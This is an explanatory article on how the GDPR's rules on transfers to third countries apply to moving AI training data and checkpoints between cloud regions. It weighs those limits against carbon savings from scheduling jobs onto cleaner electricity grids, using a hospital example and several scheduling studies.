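# The GDPR as a model for cross-border limits on moving AI training data

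## How European law limits sending personal data abroad, and what a training run moves

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, is the European Union's main data protection law. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. One of its chapters restricts how organisations may send information about people out of Europe, and many other countries have since passed laws with similar restrictions.

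These rules affect machine learning because models learn from large collections of data, often data about people, and the computing can happen almost anywhere. Cloud companies rent out processors in cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one place, and customers choose which region to use. A distant region may be cheaper, have more processors free, or run on cleaner electricity, which reduces the emissions from training. But using it requires sending the data, or something derived from it, to that region.

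### Personal data and who answers for it

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which Article 4, in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable without a name, for instance through location data or a distinctive combination of physical, genetic or social traits, so deleting the names from a file often does not take it outside the GDPR. Data is pseudonymised when an organisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Data protection explained*, such data stays personal as long as someone can use it to re-identify a person.

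The GDPR does not cover anonymous information or records about the dead, though each EU country may write its own rules for records about the dead. Both exclusions come from the GDPR's recitals, its explanatory preamble, which Alston & Bird's *GDPR* reprints. Whether data is anonymous depends on how long it would take to identify someone and on the technology available at the time, so a dataset can become personal again as methods improve.

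Training a model on personal data counts as processing it. *Core Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, a course text for data protection staff, distinguishes between training, validation and test data. The model learns patterns from the training data, and developers use the validation data to tune it and the test data to judge the result. If any of these contains personal data, the GDPR probably applies.

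The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, such as a cloud company, handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller remains responsible when it hires a processor. It may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it must have a contract with them.

Article 1 of the GDPR, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), states two purposes, which are to protect people and to let personal data move freely. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A dataset sent from Warsaw to Stockholm keeps its protection because the regulation binds organisations in all thirty EEA countries and regulators in each can enforce it. Any country outside the EEA is a third country, where local law may give the authorities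 other powers over the data and the people concerned may find it hard to get redress.

### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR never defines "transfer". The working definition comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place when three things are true at once:

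1. A controller or processor, the exporter, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes it available, to another controller or processor, the importer.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

"Makes available" includes opening an account for someone, accepting a request for remote access or handing over the password to a file. If a support technician at a separate company in a third country sees personal data on a screen while fixing a fault, that is a transfer, even though no file has left Europe.

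The requirement for two separate parties narrows what counts as a transfer. In an EDPB example, George, who works for a company in Poland, takes his laptop on a business trip to a third country and logs in to the company's databases from there. This is not a transfer, because George is part of the controller and nobody else has received the data. If he passed the data to another firm during the trip, that would be a transfer. Likewise, an organisation that processes data abroad with its own staff on its own machines is not making a transfer. But companies in one corporate group can be separate controllers or processors, so an Irish subsidiary that stores its staff records with a foreign parent is an exporter.

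A person who gives their own data to a foreign company does not make a transfer under the GDPR. When a shopper in Italy types her address into the website of a clothing company outside the EEA, there is no exporter. If the company targets European customers, the GDPR still applies to it, and it makes a transfer when it sends the data to a processor outside the EEA. By the same reasoning, a foreign AI company that collects text directly from European users would make a transfer if it sent the text to machines rented from another firm outside the EEA for training.

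These guidelines are the regulators' interpretation, and courts could disagree with it. The EDPB acknowledges that the missing definition creates legal uncertainty and that there is little case law.

An organisation that processes data abroad without making a transfer, as the law defines it, must still weigh the risks of foreign law when it decides on security measures, assesses the impact on the people concerned and plans for breaches. It may conclude that it would be unlawful to process the data in that country. The EDPB gives the example of a company that forbids its employees to take their laptops to certain countries.

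### The legal routes out

If there is a transfer, Chapter V of the GDPR governs it. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, provides the chapter's text on its page *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*. The general rule, in Article 44, allows a transfer only under the chapter's conditions, which still apply if the recipient sends the data on to another third country.

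The simplest route is an adequacy decision under Article 45. The European Commission examines a country's legal system, including the rule of law, the authorities' access to data, the independence of the regulator and people's ability to go to court. If it finds the protection adequate, data can be sent there without further safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, these transfers are then treated like transfers within the EU. A decision can cover a whole country or only a territory or sector within it. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it, and the EU's Court of Justice can strike it down.

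Without an adequacy decision, an exporter can turn to Article 46, which requires "appropriate safeguards" along with rights that people can enforce and effective legal remedies. Two of its tools matter most here:

- Standard contractual clauses are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. Exporter and importer sign them, and the importer thereby promises to handle the data to European standards. No regulator has to authorise the individual transfer.
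- Binding corporate rules are a corporate group's internal data protection code. A regulator must approve them, they must bind every member of the group concerned, and a member inside the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside it.

Article 46 also provides for approved codes of conduct and certification schemes, and for custom contracts if a regulator authorises them.

All of these tools share a weakness, which is that a contract binds the companies that sign it but not foreign governments. In 2020 the Court of Justice held in Schrems II that data sent under standard contractual clauses must have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The foreign law can differ from EU law but must not leave people substantially worse off, and the exporter must check that this standard is met.

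The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) turn this into six steps. The exporter maps its transfers, identifies the legal tool for each, assesses the destination's law and practice, adds protective measures if the assessment shows a gap, completes any formalities and repeats the exercise at intervals.

The most demanding step is the assessment, in which the exporter has to find out whether public authorities could obtain the data, through the importer or by tapping the lines, with or without the importer's knowledge. The exporter then checks whether those powers meet European standards, which require that they be limited to what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society and that the people affected can seek redress. The result can differ between two transfers to the same country because it depends on the sector, the purpose, the type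 of data and whether the importer stores the data or only views it. If a law that falls short of these standards might apply, the exporter can stop the transfer, add protective measures, or go ahead if it can document that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the law to its data and its importer.

TikTok made European users' data available by remote access from China. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) found that the company had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection, and fined it €530 million in May 2025. TikTok had standard contractual clauses and supplementary measures in place, but the regulator faulted it for not establishing that they were effective. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Irish High Court upheld the findings in June 2026, with the size of the fine still in dispute.

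Encryption is a better safeguard for storage than for training. The EDPB accepts strongly encrypted backups abroad if the exporter, or someone it trusts in the EEA or an equivalent jurisdiction, keeps sole control of the keys, but training ordinarily requires unencrypted data. In its November 2020 draft, the board found no adequate safeguard for cloud companies that need data "in the clear", or for remote access for business purposes, according to a commentary on Mondaq. This is a serious obstacle to training, but only in a country that fails the assessment.

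Pseudonymisation may make a transfer possible. The EDPB accepts it for research data if the exporter keeps control of the key and foreign authorities could not identify anyone even by combining the records with information they already hold. The second condition is hard to meet for detailed medical histories.

The last route is Article 49, a list of exceptions for specific situations. For example, an exporter may transfer data if the person explicitly consents after being warned of the risks, or if the transfer is necessary for a contract with them, for important reasons of public interest, for legal claims or to save a life. If no other route or exception is available, an exporter may rely on its "compelling legitimate interests", but only for transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people, and it must notify the regulator. The EDPB interprets all of these exceptions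 narrowly and says they must not become the rule. They are a poor fit for a training programme that repeatedly sends large datasets abroad.

### Transfer limits and data localisation

The GDPR sets conditions for sending data out of Europe, and an exporter that meets them may use a data centre anywhere. This differs from data localisation, which requires organisations to store or process data inside a country. *Global Governance of Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise treats localisation and transfer tools under separate headings in its chapters on Brazil and China.

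If a country fails the assessment and no extra measure can make up for the missing protection, the exporter must not send the data there. For that organisation, the effect in practice is close to a localisation rule. Article 49 also lets the EU or a member state expressly limit transfers of particular categories of data to countries without an adequacy decision, if there are important reasons of public interest. Health records are a plausible category for such limits.

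### What a training run moves

Suppose an organisation rents several hundred processors in a cloud region for two weeks. It uploads a dataset, and the software feeds the examples to the model in small batches. For each batch, the software measures the model's error and computes a gradient: one number per parameter, indicating how that parameter should change. It then updates the model,

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient,

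and repeats this many thousands of times. Several kinds of material may cross a border along the way.

- The raw dataset is the clearest case. If it contains information about identifiable people, sending it to another organisation in a third country is a transfer.
- Copies and backups are easier to overlook. Storage services often duplicate files in case of a fault, and engineers make extracts for testing. A backup with a provider in a third country is a transfer even if the training itself never leaves the EEA.
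- Checkpoints are saved copies of the partly trained model. They let a run resume after a crash, or resume somewhere else. A checkpoint holds parameters, usually with some bookkeeping for the training algorithm, and no patient files or messages as such.
- Gradients stay within one site in ordinary training. They travel if several distant sites train one model together. For a model with a billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each full exchange is about two gigabytes before compression.
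- Logs record errors, file names, sometimes samples of the data, and the accounts of the people who ran the job. The EDPB warns that times of access and device characteristics can identify a person when names are missing.
- Remote access moves no files on purpose. An outside contractor in a third country who opens the dataset to investigate a failed run still causes a transfer.

Lawyers and regulators dispute whether checkpoints and gradients are personal data, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. Even if they are not, the limits on sending personal data abroad could still restrict a run that moves halfway through to follow cheap or clean power, because the new site needs the remaining training data as well as the checkpoint.

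Choosing a cloud region therefore settles only part of the legal question. The customer also has to know where backups are stored, which companies provide support, and where they provide it from. The EDPB tells users of international cloud services to check whether their data will go to third countries, unless the provider is based in the EEA and its contract clearly rules out any processing there.

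### How to tell whether electricity is cleaner

The environmental case for moving a run rests on carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent that each kilowatt-hour of electricity causes. For a job that uses E₁ kilowatt-hours at its original site and E₂ at the new one, with carbon intensities I₁ and I₂, the saving is

E₁ × I₁ − E₂ × I₂.

The two energy figures can differ, because one data centre may be more efficient than the other and because moving data takes energy too.

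Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it generates. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) cites life-cycle figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of 48 grams for solar and 820 for coal. In an hour when solar farms supply 70% of the electricity and coal plants 30%, the average is 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 820, or about 280 grams.

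Marginal carbon intensity measures the emissions added by one more kilowatt-hour of demand. It is about 820 grams if a coal plant burns more fuel to serve the new job, and close to zero if grid operators were turning solar farms down for lack of demand. The average is 280 grams in both cases.

Moving a job changes demand in two places, so marginal rates are the right measure. *CATS* (2026), on a simulator for scheduling AI work around emissions, uses them throughout for this reason and warns that average rates can mislead a scheduler. *Ichnos+* (2026), on the footprint of scientific computing, agrees in theory but notes that average rates are easier to get and that emissions accounting relies on them.

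Nobody can observe the marginal figure. It depends on which power plant would respond to a small change in demand, so analysts have to estimate it with models of past grid behaviour. Wiesner and Kao argue that this makes it unreliable both for accounting and for deciding when to run a job, and note that Electricity Maps, a major data provider, has stopped supporting it. They would rather have grid operators report directly how much surplus power is going to waste. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) gives a small illustration from two days exactly a week apart in January 2023. The average followed a similar pattern on both days, but the marginal figure varied significantly.

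So an estimate of the emissions a move would save needs to be labelled with what it measures. A figure based on averages measures the fall in the organisation's reported emissions, which may differ considerably from the change in power plant emissions.

### One hospital, four possible sites

A Polish hospital wants to train a model that predicts which patients will need to return after treatment. It replaces the names in its records with codes and keeps the key that links them, so the records of living patients remain personal data. The hospital is the controller, and the cloud company it rents machines from is its processor. In this example, a separate local company operates each of the cloud company's sites.

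Many of the hospital's duties are the same wherever the machines are. It needs a legal basis for using the records and must meet the GDPR's stricter conditions for health data, as well as any that Polish law adds. It must limit the records to what the model needs, sign a contract with the processor, secure the data, tell patients what it is doing and be ready to report a breach. It would normally also need to carry out a data protection impact assessment for a project of this kind.

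In Warsaw there is no transfer, so Chapter V requires nothing. That could change if a support team at a separate company outside the EEA has access to the records, or if the cloud company has a foreign owner. Using an American group's subsidiary, for example, is not a transfer as long as the data stays in the EEA and nobody outside it has access. But an American authority might order the subsidiary to hand over data, and complying would be a transfer. The EDPB expects the controller to examine that risk before signing the contract.

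The result is the same for Stockholm. The records cross a national border but stay in the EEA, so the hospital needs no adequacy decision, special clauses or assessment of Swedish surveillance law. The checks on support staff and foreign owners apply as they do in Warsaw.

The UK is a third country, so sending the records to London is a transfer. The European Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK in December 2025, and the decision runs until 27 December 2031 (*Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The hospital can therefore send the records without standard contractual clauses or an assessment of British law. It should tell patients that their data is going to the UK, monitor whether the decision remains in force, and find out whether the British company passes any data on to another country.

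For Virginia, the answer depends on the company running the site. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in which American companies publicly commit to a set of privacy rules. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that the framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants and a challenge pending at the Court of Justice. If the company takes part and its commitments cover this data, the hospital can proceed much as it would in London.

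If not, the hospital will probably need standard contractual clauses and its own assessment of American law. The EDPB used the United States as an example in 2021 because a surveillance law, FISA 702, can oblige the companies it covers to turn over data they hold, and possibly the encryption keys. The safeguards behind the Commission's 2023 decision came after that example, so the assessment may well be more favourable today, but the hospital still has to make it and keep a record. Asking every patient for explicit consent would be laborious, and Article 49 doesn't let public authorities rely on consent when exercising their public powers, which could matter for a state hospital.

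The hospital would still face the transfer rules if it kept the machines in Warsaw and hired a Virginia firm to run the training remotely. It makes a transfer to the United States once the firm's engineers can open the records, and under this arrangement it would not benefit from Virginia's electricity.

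## The view that transfer rules keep training away from cleaner grids

In the hospital example, Virginia could be used only under certain conditions. Several researchers in low-carbon computing see such conditions as an obstacle to cutting emissions. They want to run each job where electricity is cleanest, which they call spatial shifting, but data protection law rules out some of those places.

*Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling* (2025) contains a blunt version of this view, in which data sovereignty rules confine training data to its region of origin. That describes data localisation, which is stricter than what the GDPR requires, but a more careful version of the argument is harder to dismiss.

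### Why training looks like the ideal job to move

AI training can run far from users because nobody waits for an individual training step, whereas a computer answering someone's request cannot be too far away. *A User-centric Kubernetes-based Architecture for Green Cloud Computing* (Zanotto, Vicentini and colleagues, 2025) uses training as its example of work that can move to a cleaner region because network delay hardly affects it. A training run can also stop at a checkpoint and resume hours later, or in another country.

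Developers already move training runs. *Thomson* (2026) reports that its team shifted training between regions of the same cloud provider several times. The team was looking for available processors, not clean power, but the technical task is similar. Staying in one place can have drawbacks too. *PowerScale* (2026) explains that when the power available to a data centre drops, the operator has to slow training down, which delays the run and leaves processors idle.

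Training on cleaner grids could cut emissions substantially, at least in theory. Carbon intensity varies more than tenfold across regions and over time, according to *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026). A run that uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours causes 40 tonnes of emissions at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and 4 tonnes at 40 grams. Fortune (2024) reported that software to exploit such differences was already spreading. The technique, pioneered by Google, finds places with surplus solar and wind power and increases data centre work there.

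Chapter V of the GDPR has no exception for transfers that would cut emissions, so a cleaner grid at the destination does not by itself make a prohibited transfer lawful. The public-interest exception is unlikely to help a company that retrains its models every month.

Speed is also a problem. A scheduler, the software that decides where and when jobs run, can choose a new site every fifteen minutes, but nobody can assess a foreign country's surveillance law that quickly. The organisation therefore has to approve every destination in advance, sign the contracts and keep its assessments up to date. If there are ten candidate countries, it may well approve only one or two. The rules would then keep training away from clean grids that the law would have allowed. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it holds even if no country fails the assessment. It is also the hardest to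 check, and none of the scheduling studies discussed below measures this effect.

### The Follow-the-Sun study

Much of the argument depends on how much carbon moving a training job would save. Vergallo, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint*, estimated the savings for training in Europe. "Follow-the-Sun" means moving a job from region to region to use cleaner power, solar or otherwise. The researchers measured energy use but simulated the moves.

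The researchers trained four fraud-detection systems on a machine with one Nvidia A100 processor at CINECA, an Italian computing centre, and recorded energy use every five minutes. The training data was a 2-gigabyte table of 4.5 million transactions from a mid-sized Italian bank. The quickest system, a support vector machine, took 2.5 hours and used 0.493 kilowatt-hours. An autoencoder took 3.5 hours and an isolation forest took 4.25 hours. The slowest, a neural network called HF-SCA, took 16 hours and used 3.31 kilowatt-hours, mainly because the search for good settings meant training 108 versions.

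They then calculated what each job would have emitted in 2021 in Milan, Paris, Frankfurt, Zaragoza, London, Dublin and Stockholm, which all host Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud regions. They used marginal intensities from WattTime, a data provider, and six starting days in each month.

The basic rule divides a job into time slots. For each slot, the scheduler multiplies the energy the job will use by the marginal intensity in each city, and runs the slot in the city with the lowest result. The total for a job of k slots is

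O = E₁ × I₁,best + E₂ × I₂,best + … + Eₖ × Iₖ,best,

where E is the energy used in a slot and I,best is the intensity in the city chosen for it. The study applies the same energy figures to every city, so in effect the rule looks for the lowest intensity.

In this example with invented numbers, three slots and three cities are available for a job. Intensities are in grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Slot | Energy (kWh) | Milan | Dublin | Zaragoza | City chosen | Emissions |
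|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 420 | 380 | 450 | Dublin | 76 g |
| 2 | 0.3 | 450 | 480 | 360 | Zaragoza | 108 g |
| 3 | 0.2 | 400 | 430 | 410 | Milan | 80 g |

The job emits 264 grams. If it had stayed in Milan throughout, it would have emitted 299 grams, so moving twice saves about 12%.

This version starts at a fixed time and never waits. A second version, with a flexible start, repeats the calculation for every possible starting time within a window and picks the one with the lowest total. Vergallo and colleagues compared both versions with two methods from earlier research that keep the job in one city. One, Flexible Start, waits for the best time to begin and then runs the job without a break. The other, Pause and Resume, runs it only during the cleanest intervals. In the figures below, the three methods that wait have 24 hours beyond the job's normal length to finish.

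| Method | Changes city? | Average delay | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Start | No | 7 h 54 min | 5.7% |
| Pause and Resume | No | 11 h 15 min | 6.5% |
| Follow-the-Sun, fixed start | Yes | None | 5.9% |
| Follow-the-Sun, flexible start | Yes | 15 h 36 min | 14.6% |

Moving training to a cleaner grid saves about as much on its own as waiting does, and the model is still ready on time. The 14.6% saving requires both, and the average falls to about 8% if the organisation has six spare hours instead of 24.

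The saving also shrinks for longer jobs, because they have to run through clean and dirty hours alike. With the full 24 hours to spare, the three shorter workloads saved about 16% and the 16-hour one saved 10%. Large models train for weeks, and Vergallo and colleagues leave jobs of more than 24 hours for further study. They also conclude that it matters little how often the scheduler looks for a better city. Most of their results support this, but when the dataset moved during training, the longest job's saving fell from 9.8% with a check every half hour to 5.3% with a check every hour.

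A saving of 5.9% is small compared with a tenfold range in carbon intensity, probably in part because it was calculated from marginal figures. The longest job used 3.31 kilowatt-hours and emitted more than 1,600 grams, or over 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the usual figure for a gas plant. This suggests that a fossil-fuel plant often supplied the extra electricity, even in cities whose average supply is clean. If so, moving jobs saved less than the average intensities would suggest.

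The simulation makes moving training look easier than it is, partly because it ignores the time needed to send the data. That is reasonable for this dataset, which compresses to about 0.32 gigabytes. At the study's rate of 0.023 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, sending it uses less than a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. But training often involves hundreds of terabytes, according to *Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling*. Sending 100 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, by which time the period of cleaner electricity may be over. At the study's energy rate, it also uses 2,300 kilowatt-hours.

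The simulation also assumes that every site has a free processor whenever the job arrives. The Thomson team found that few locations could supply a large enough group of connected processors at an acceptable price, and the list of those locations kept changing. Vergallo and colleagues acknowledge that queues could form at the cleanest sites and that reserving idle machines in several cities costs money. They leave out the time and energy needed to stop and restart a job, and their scheduler uses historical carbon intensities where a real one would have to rely on forecasts. A larger analysis of 123 cloud regions, which *Pre-emptive Carbon Aware Scheduling for Edge Workloads* (2026) summarises, likewise found that practical savings fall short of the ideal.

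### Whether the GDPR restricted that study at all

Vergallo and colleagues write that they chose only European cities to avoid violating the GDPR. In a table comparing the methods, they list the GDPR as a limitation of both forms of Follow-the-Sun, which relocate training to save carbon, but not of the two methods that rely on waiting.

The GDPR's transfer rules do almost nothing to restrict moving training data among the seven chosen cities. Six are in the EEA, so Chapter V does not apply to transfers between them. London is in a third country, but the adequacy decision for the UK now covers it.

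It is also unclear whether the GDPR applied to the data. Vergallo and colleagues describe the features in the bank's table as anonymised. If nobody could reasonably link a row to a customer, the table was not personal data, and the GDPR did not restrict where they could send it. But people often use "anonymised" for data that is only pseudonymised, and a bank may be able to match a row of transactions to its own records. Even if the data was personal, there were legal routes to sites outside Europe, so the GDPR does not support the choice of cities in either case.

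Pausing a job until the grid is cleaner does not avoid the transfer rules, although the table implies that it does. If a European company trains on another firm's machines in Virginia, the job involves a transfer whether it stays there and pauses overnight or moves there from Frankfurt.

The study therefore does not estimate how much the GDPR adds to carbon emissions, but it does give a rough idea of the effect of a much stricter rule. If a law tied a dataset to a single city, an organisation with time to spare would save 6.5% through Pause and Resume instead of 14.6%, a loss of about eight percentage points. An organisation that could not wait would lose its entire 5.9% saving. To measure the effect of the GDPR itself, researchers would need to run the simulation with sites outside Europe, run it again without those the law excludes, and compare the results.

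The choice of cities lends some support to the argument about caution. The researchers considered their dataset anonymised and were running a simulation in which no data would move, yet they still gave the GDPR as a reason for leaving out the rest of the world. They also had a practical reason, since similar distances between sites made their estimate of the energy used to send data more reliable. One study is weak evidence, but a company's lawyers could easily be at least as careful with real customers' records.

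### The law as a list of permitted sites

Newer research offers a simple way to put the law into a scheduler. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, study inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, but their method would work equally well for training. Each combination of a job and a site gets a legal value of 1 if the job may run there and 0 if it may not. A second value records whether the site is technically suitable. The permitted set for job k is then

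Fₖ = {sites i where delay ≤ the job's limit, legal value = 1 and technical value = 1}.

The scheduler compares electricity price, carbon, delay and the cost of moving only for sites in this set. It excludes any site with a legal value of 0, however clean its electricity.

Suppose the three-slot example had a fourth site, in a third country, with an intensity of 300 grams in every slot. A scheduler free to use it would run the whole job there, emitting 210 grams. If the law excludes the site, the lowest possible total is 264 grams, which is 54 grams more. If the fourth site's intensity were 390 grams instead, it would be the cleanest choice only in the third slot, and excluding it would add 2 grams. The increase depends on how much cleaner the excluded sites are than the best permitted one, hour by hour, so forbidding one country may raise emissions more than forbidding many.

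Some schedulers instead handle limits by adding a penalty to an undesirable site's score. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, argues that penalties are unsuitable for enforcing a legal maximum, because the scheduler will still pick the site whenever other benefits outweigh the penalty. Cruzes is discussing carbon and water limits, but the same reasoning applies to forbidden transfers. A scheduler that only penalized unlawful sites would break the law when doing so saved the most carbon. Cruzes would make the carbon limit absolute as well. If the legal and environmental limits together rule out every site, the operator has to build new infrastructure or run less work.

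A value of 0 or 1 is still a crude description of the GDPR. Two companies in the same Virginia town might need separate entries, and a court ruling could suddenly change an entry. Many destinations are also usable only after an organisation has paid for contracts, legal advice and an assessment, mostly before the first job runs. A scheduler could treat this as a fixed cost of adding a site. A distant clean site would then be worthwhile for an organisation with a large, steady training programme, but not for one with a single small run. None of these papers models the law this way.

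Luo and Yang did not apply their own legal filter, which they list as a future extension. Their simulation sends work freely between ten places, including Virginia, Frankfurt, Dubai, Beijing and São Paulo. In the main scenario, about 38% of the work, measured by energy, moved away from its home region, and emissions fell by 7.4%. Most of the offline batch work, which resembles training in its tolerance for delay, went to sites with favourable electricity. Some of the largest flows ran from Singapore to Dubai, from Virginia to São Paulo and from London to Virginia. A legal filter might close some of these routes to personal data. Luo and Yang call their figures illustrative, and the simulation cannot show how much of the 7.4% reduction would remain with such a filter in place.

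In *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land Use Footprints*, Attenni, Moawad and colleagues (2025) simulated a week of large data-processing jobs across AWS sites in Virginia, California, Frankfurt, London and Stockholm. Moving jobs between sites cut the carbon, water or land footprint by 20–45%, depending on which of the three the scheduler was set to reduce. Delaying them cut it by 6–12%, even when jobs could wait up to 48 hours. They acknowledge that the simulation leaves out legal limits and that privacy and sovereignty rules could prevent some of the moves. They recommend delaying jobs that cannot be moved.

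Moving jobs does much better than delaying them here, whereas the two did about equally well in the Follow-the-Sun study. The studies differ in their jobs, their sites and how they measure carbon. Attenni and colleagues used average intensities, which emphasise the difference between grids such as Sweden's and Germany's. When their scheduler minimised carbon, it sent about half the jobs to Stockholm, which an organisation elsewhere in the EEA can use without making a transfer. So even the 20–45% figure does not measure what European law prevents.

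Once a dataset has reached a new region, the simulation keeps a copy there for later jobs, which saves energy. When the scheduler minimised carbon, moving data accounted for about 7% of the carbon footprint with stored copies and nearly 13% without them. This assumption deserves more legal attention than it gets, because if the data is personal, the scheduler gradually leaves copies of people's records in several countries. The controller has to secure all of them, delete them when they are no longer needed, and keep checking the legal basis for those in third countries.

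Topcu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say even less about the law. They mention the GDPR once, in the introduction, as a limit on where a scheduler may send requests to a language model. Their simulation distributes requests among sixteen data centres in northern Europe, the eastern United States, Asia and South America with no legal restriction. This cuts emissions by up to 60% compared with an even distribution. Their discussion of limitations covers the hardware, the validation and the kind of conversations they simulated, but not the law. A European user's request can easily contain personal data, so some of the routes behind that reduction might need a legal basis, which the simulation assumes exists.

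Two tests that Topcu and colleagues ran for engineering reasons bear on the question. In one, they halved the number of data centres and doubled the size of each, keeping total capacity the same. Under heavy load, the saving for one model dropped to about 23%, which they attribute to having fewer clean sites to choose from. In the other, they compared hours when carbon intensity was similar across the data centres with hours when it differed widely. Under heavy load, the saving for the same model was 13% in the most uniform hours and 39% in the most varied. Both results fit the arithmetic of the fourth site, in which an exclusion matters to the extent that it removes the cleanest sites. Neither result shows which sites European law would exclude, because the sites were not chosen by legal status.

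## The view that the cleanest grids are already within legal reach

The legal status of the world's cleanest grids supports the view that the GDPR does little harm to the climate. Several of these grids are inside the EEA, where a European organisation can train on personal data without transferring it out of the area, and some others are in countries with an adequacy decision. On this view, a company in Warsaw or Frankfurt that wants cleaner electricity can almost always get it lawfully. If the company stays where it is, the reason is more likely to be price, habit or a shortage of processors than the GDPR.

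### Twelve grids and their legal status

The table below gives each country's average carbon intensity and the emissions from a training run that uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 10 million kilowatt-hours, of electricity. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (Schmid, Eichler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, cites an estimate of about one-eighth as much for GPT-3, an early large language model. Each gram per kilowatt-hour adds 10 tonnes to the run's emissions.

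No single source covers all twelve countries. The figures for Norway, Switzerland, Sweden and France are for 2023 and come from *European Countries With the Lowest Electricity Emissions*, which uses data from the research group Ember and the Energy Institute. Those for New Zealand and Poland come from *2025 Electricity Emission Factors*, a list published by the engineering company ABB. The rest are the 2024 figures that Schmid and colleagues use.

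| Place | Legal status for an exporter in the EEA | Grams per kWh | Emissions of a 10 GWh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | EEA | 30 | 300 t |
| Switzerland | Adequacy decision | 35 | 350 t |
| Sweden | EEA | 41 | 410 t |
| France | EEA | 56 | 560 t |
| New Zealand | Adequacy decision | 90 | 900 t |
| Canada | Adequacy decision for commercial organisations only | 170 | 1,700 t |
| United Kingdom | Adequacy decision | 238 | 2,380 t |
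| United States | Adequacy decision for Data Privacy Framework members only | 369 | 3,690 t |
| Germany | EEA | 381 | 3,810 t |
| Singapore | No decision | 471 | 4,710 t |
| Poland | EEA | 544 | 5,440 t |
| India | No decision | 713 | 7,130 t |

Moving the run from Poland to Norway cuts its emissions by 5,140 tonnes, or about 94%, and involves no transfer under the GDPR. Leaving the permitted area would save nothing more, because neither of the two countries without an adequacy decision has a grid as clean as Norway's. Even a zero-emission site outside that area could save only another 300 tonnes, less than 6% of the run's emissions in Poland.

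These figures are approximate. ABB's are lower than the others wherever they overlap: 10 grams for Sweden, 175 for the UK and 331 for the United States. This is probably because ABB counts only the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, while the Ember data includes emissions from building dams, reactors and wind turbines. A comparable figure for Poland would therefore probably be higher than 544, which would make the move to Norway look even better. The order of the cleanest grids can also change. Electricity Maps' *Germany Electricity Grid* gives 40 grams for the electricity Germany imported from France in 2025 and 42 for its imports from Norway, both less than a tenth of the Polish figure.

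Data can also legally move to other places with clean grids. Iceland, which is in the EEA, has even lower emissions per kilowatt-hour than Norway in the Ember data. In January 2026 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Canada's average combines very different provincial grids, and Quebec's, which relies on hydropower, is about as clean as those of the Nordic countries. Canada's adequacy decision covers only organisations subject to the federal privacy law for businesses, so an exporter has to check that the recipient is one of them.

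### How much moving could save

*On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (Sukprasert et al., first posted in 2023) is the best-known attempt to calculate the limits of carbon savings from moving and delaying cloud work. The final version appeared at the EuroSys conference in April 2024. Its electricity data covers 2020 to 2022, so the exact figures are out of date.

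They took hourly average carbon intensities for 123 regions and simulated what jobs of different lengths would emit if started at each hour of the year. To find the largest possible saving, they assumed that the scheduler knew future carbon intensities perfectly and that moving a job took no time or energy.

Sweden had the cleanest grid, at about 16 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 368 across all the regions. If every region sent all its work to Sweden, emissions would fall by 96%. European grids averaged about 280 grams, so moving only European work there would cut its emissions by roughly 94%. An organisation in the EEA could make that saving without transferring data outside the EEA.

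The final version gives the reduction for Europe as 24%, but also as 281 grams, which is 76% of the world average it uses as a baseline. The first version, *Quantifying the Benefits of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023), gives 76%, so the 24% is probably an error, and it could mislead anyone trying to work out how much European data law limits carbon savings.

The first version also compared pairs of Google Cloud locations. When jobs could move only within Europe, the results were almost the same as when they could go anywhere, because many of the cleanest regions are European. When jobs could move only within Asia, the largest saving fell from 96.5% to 40.5%. Sukprasert and colleagues name the GDPR as a reason jobs might have to stay in one part of the world, and say that such restrictions greatly reduce savings. But their example of a large reduction is Asia, and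 their European results show almost no reduction.

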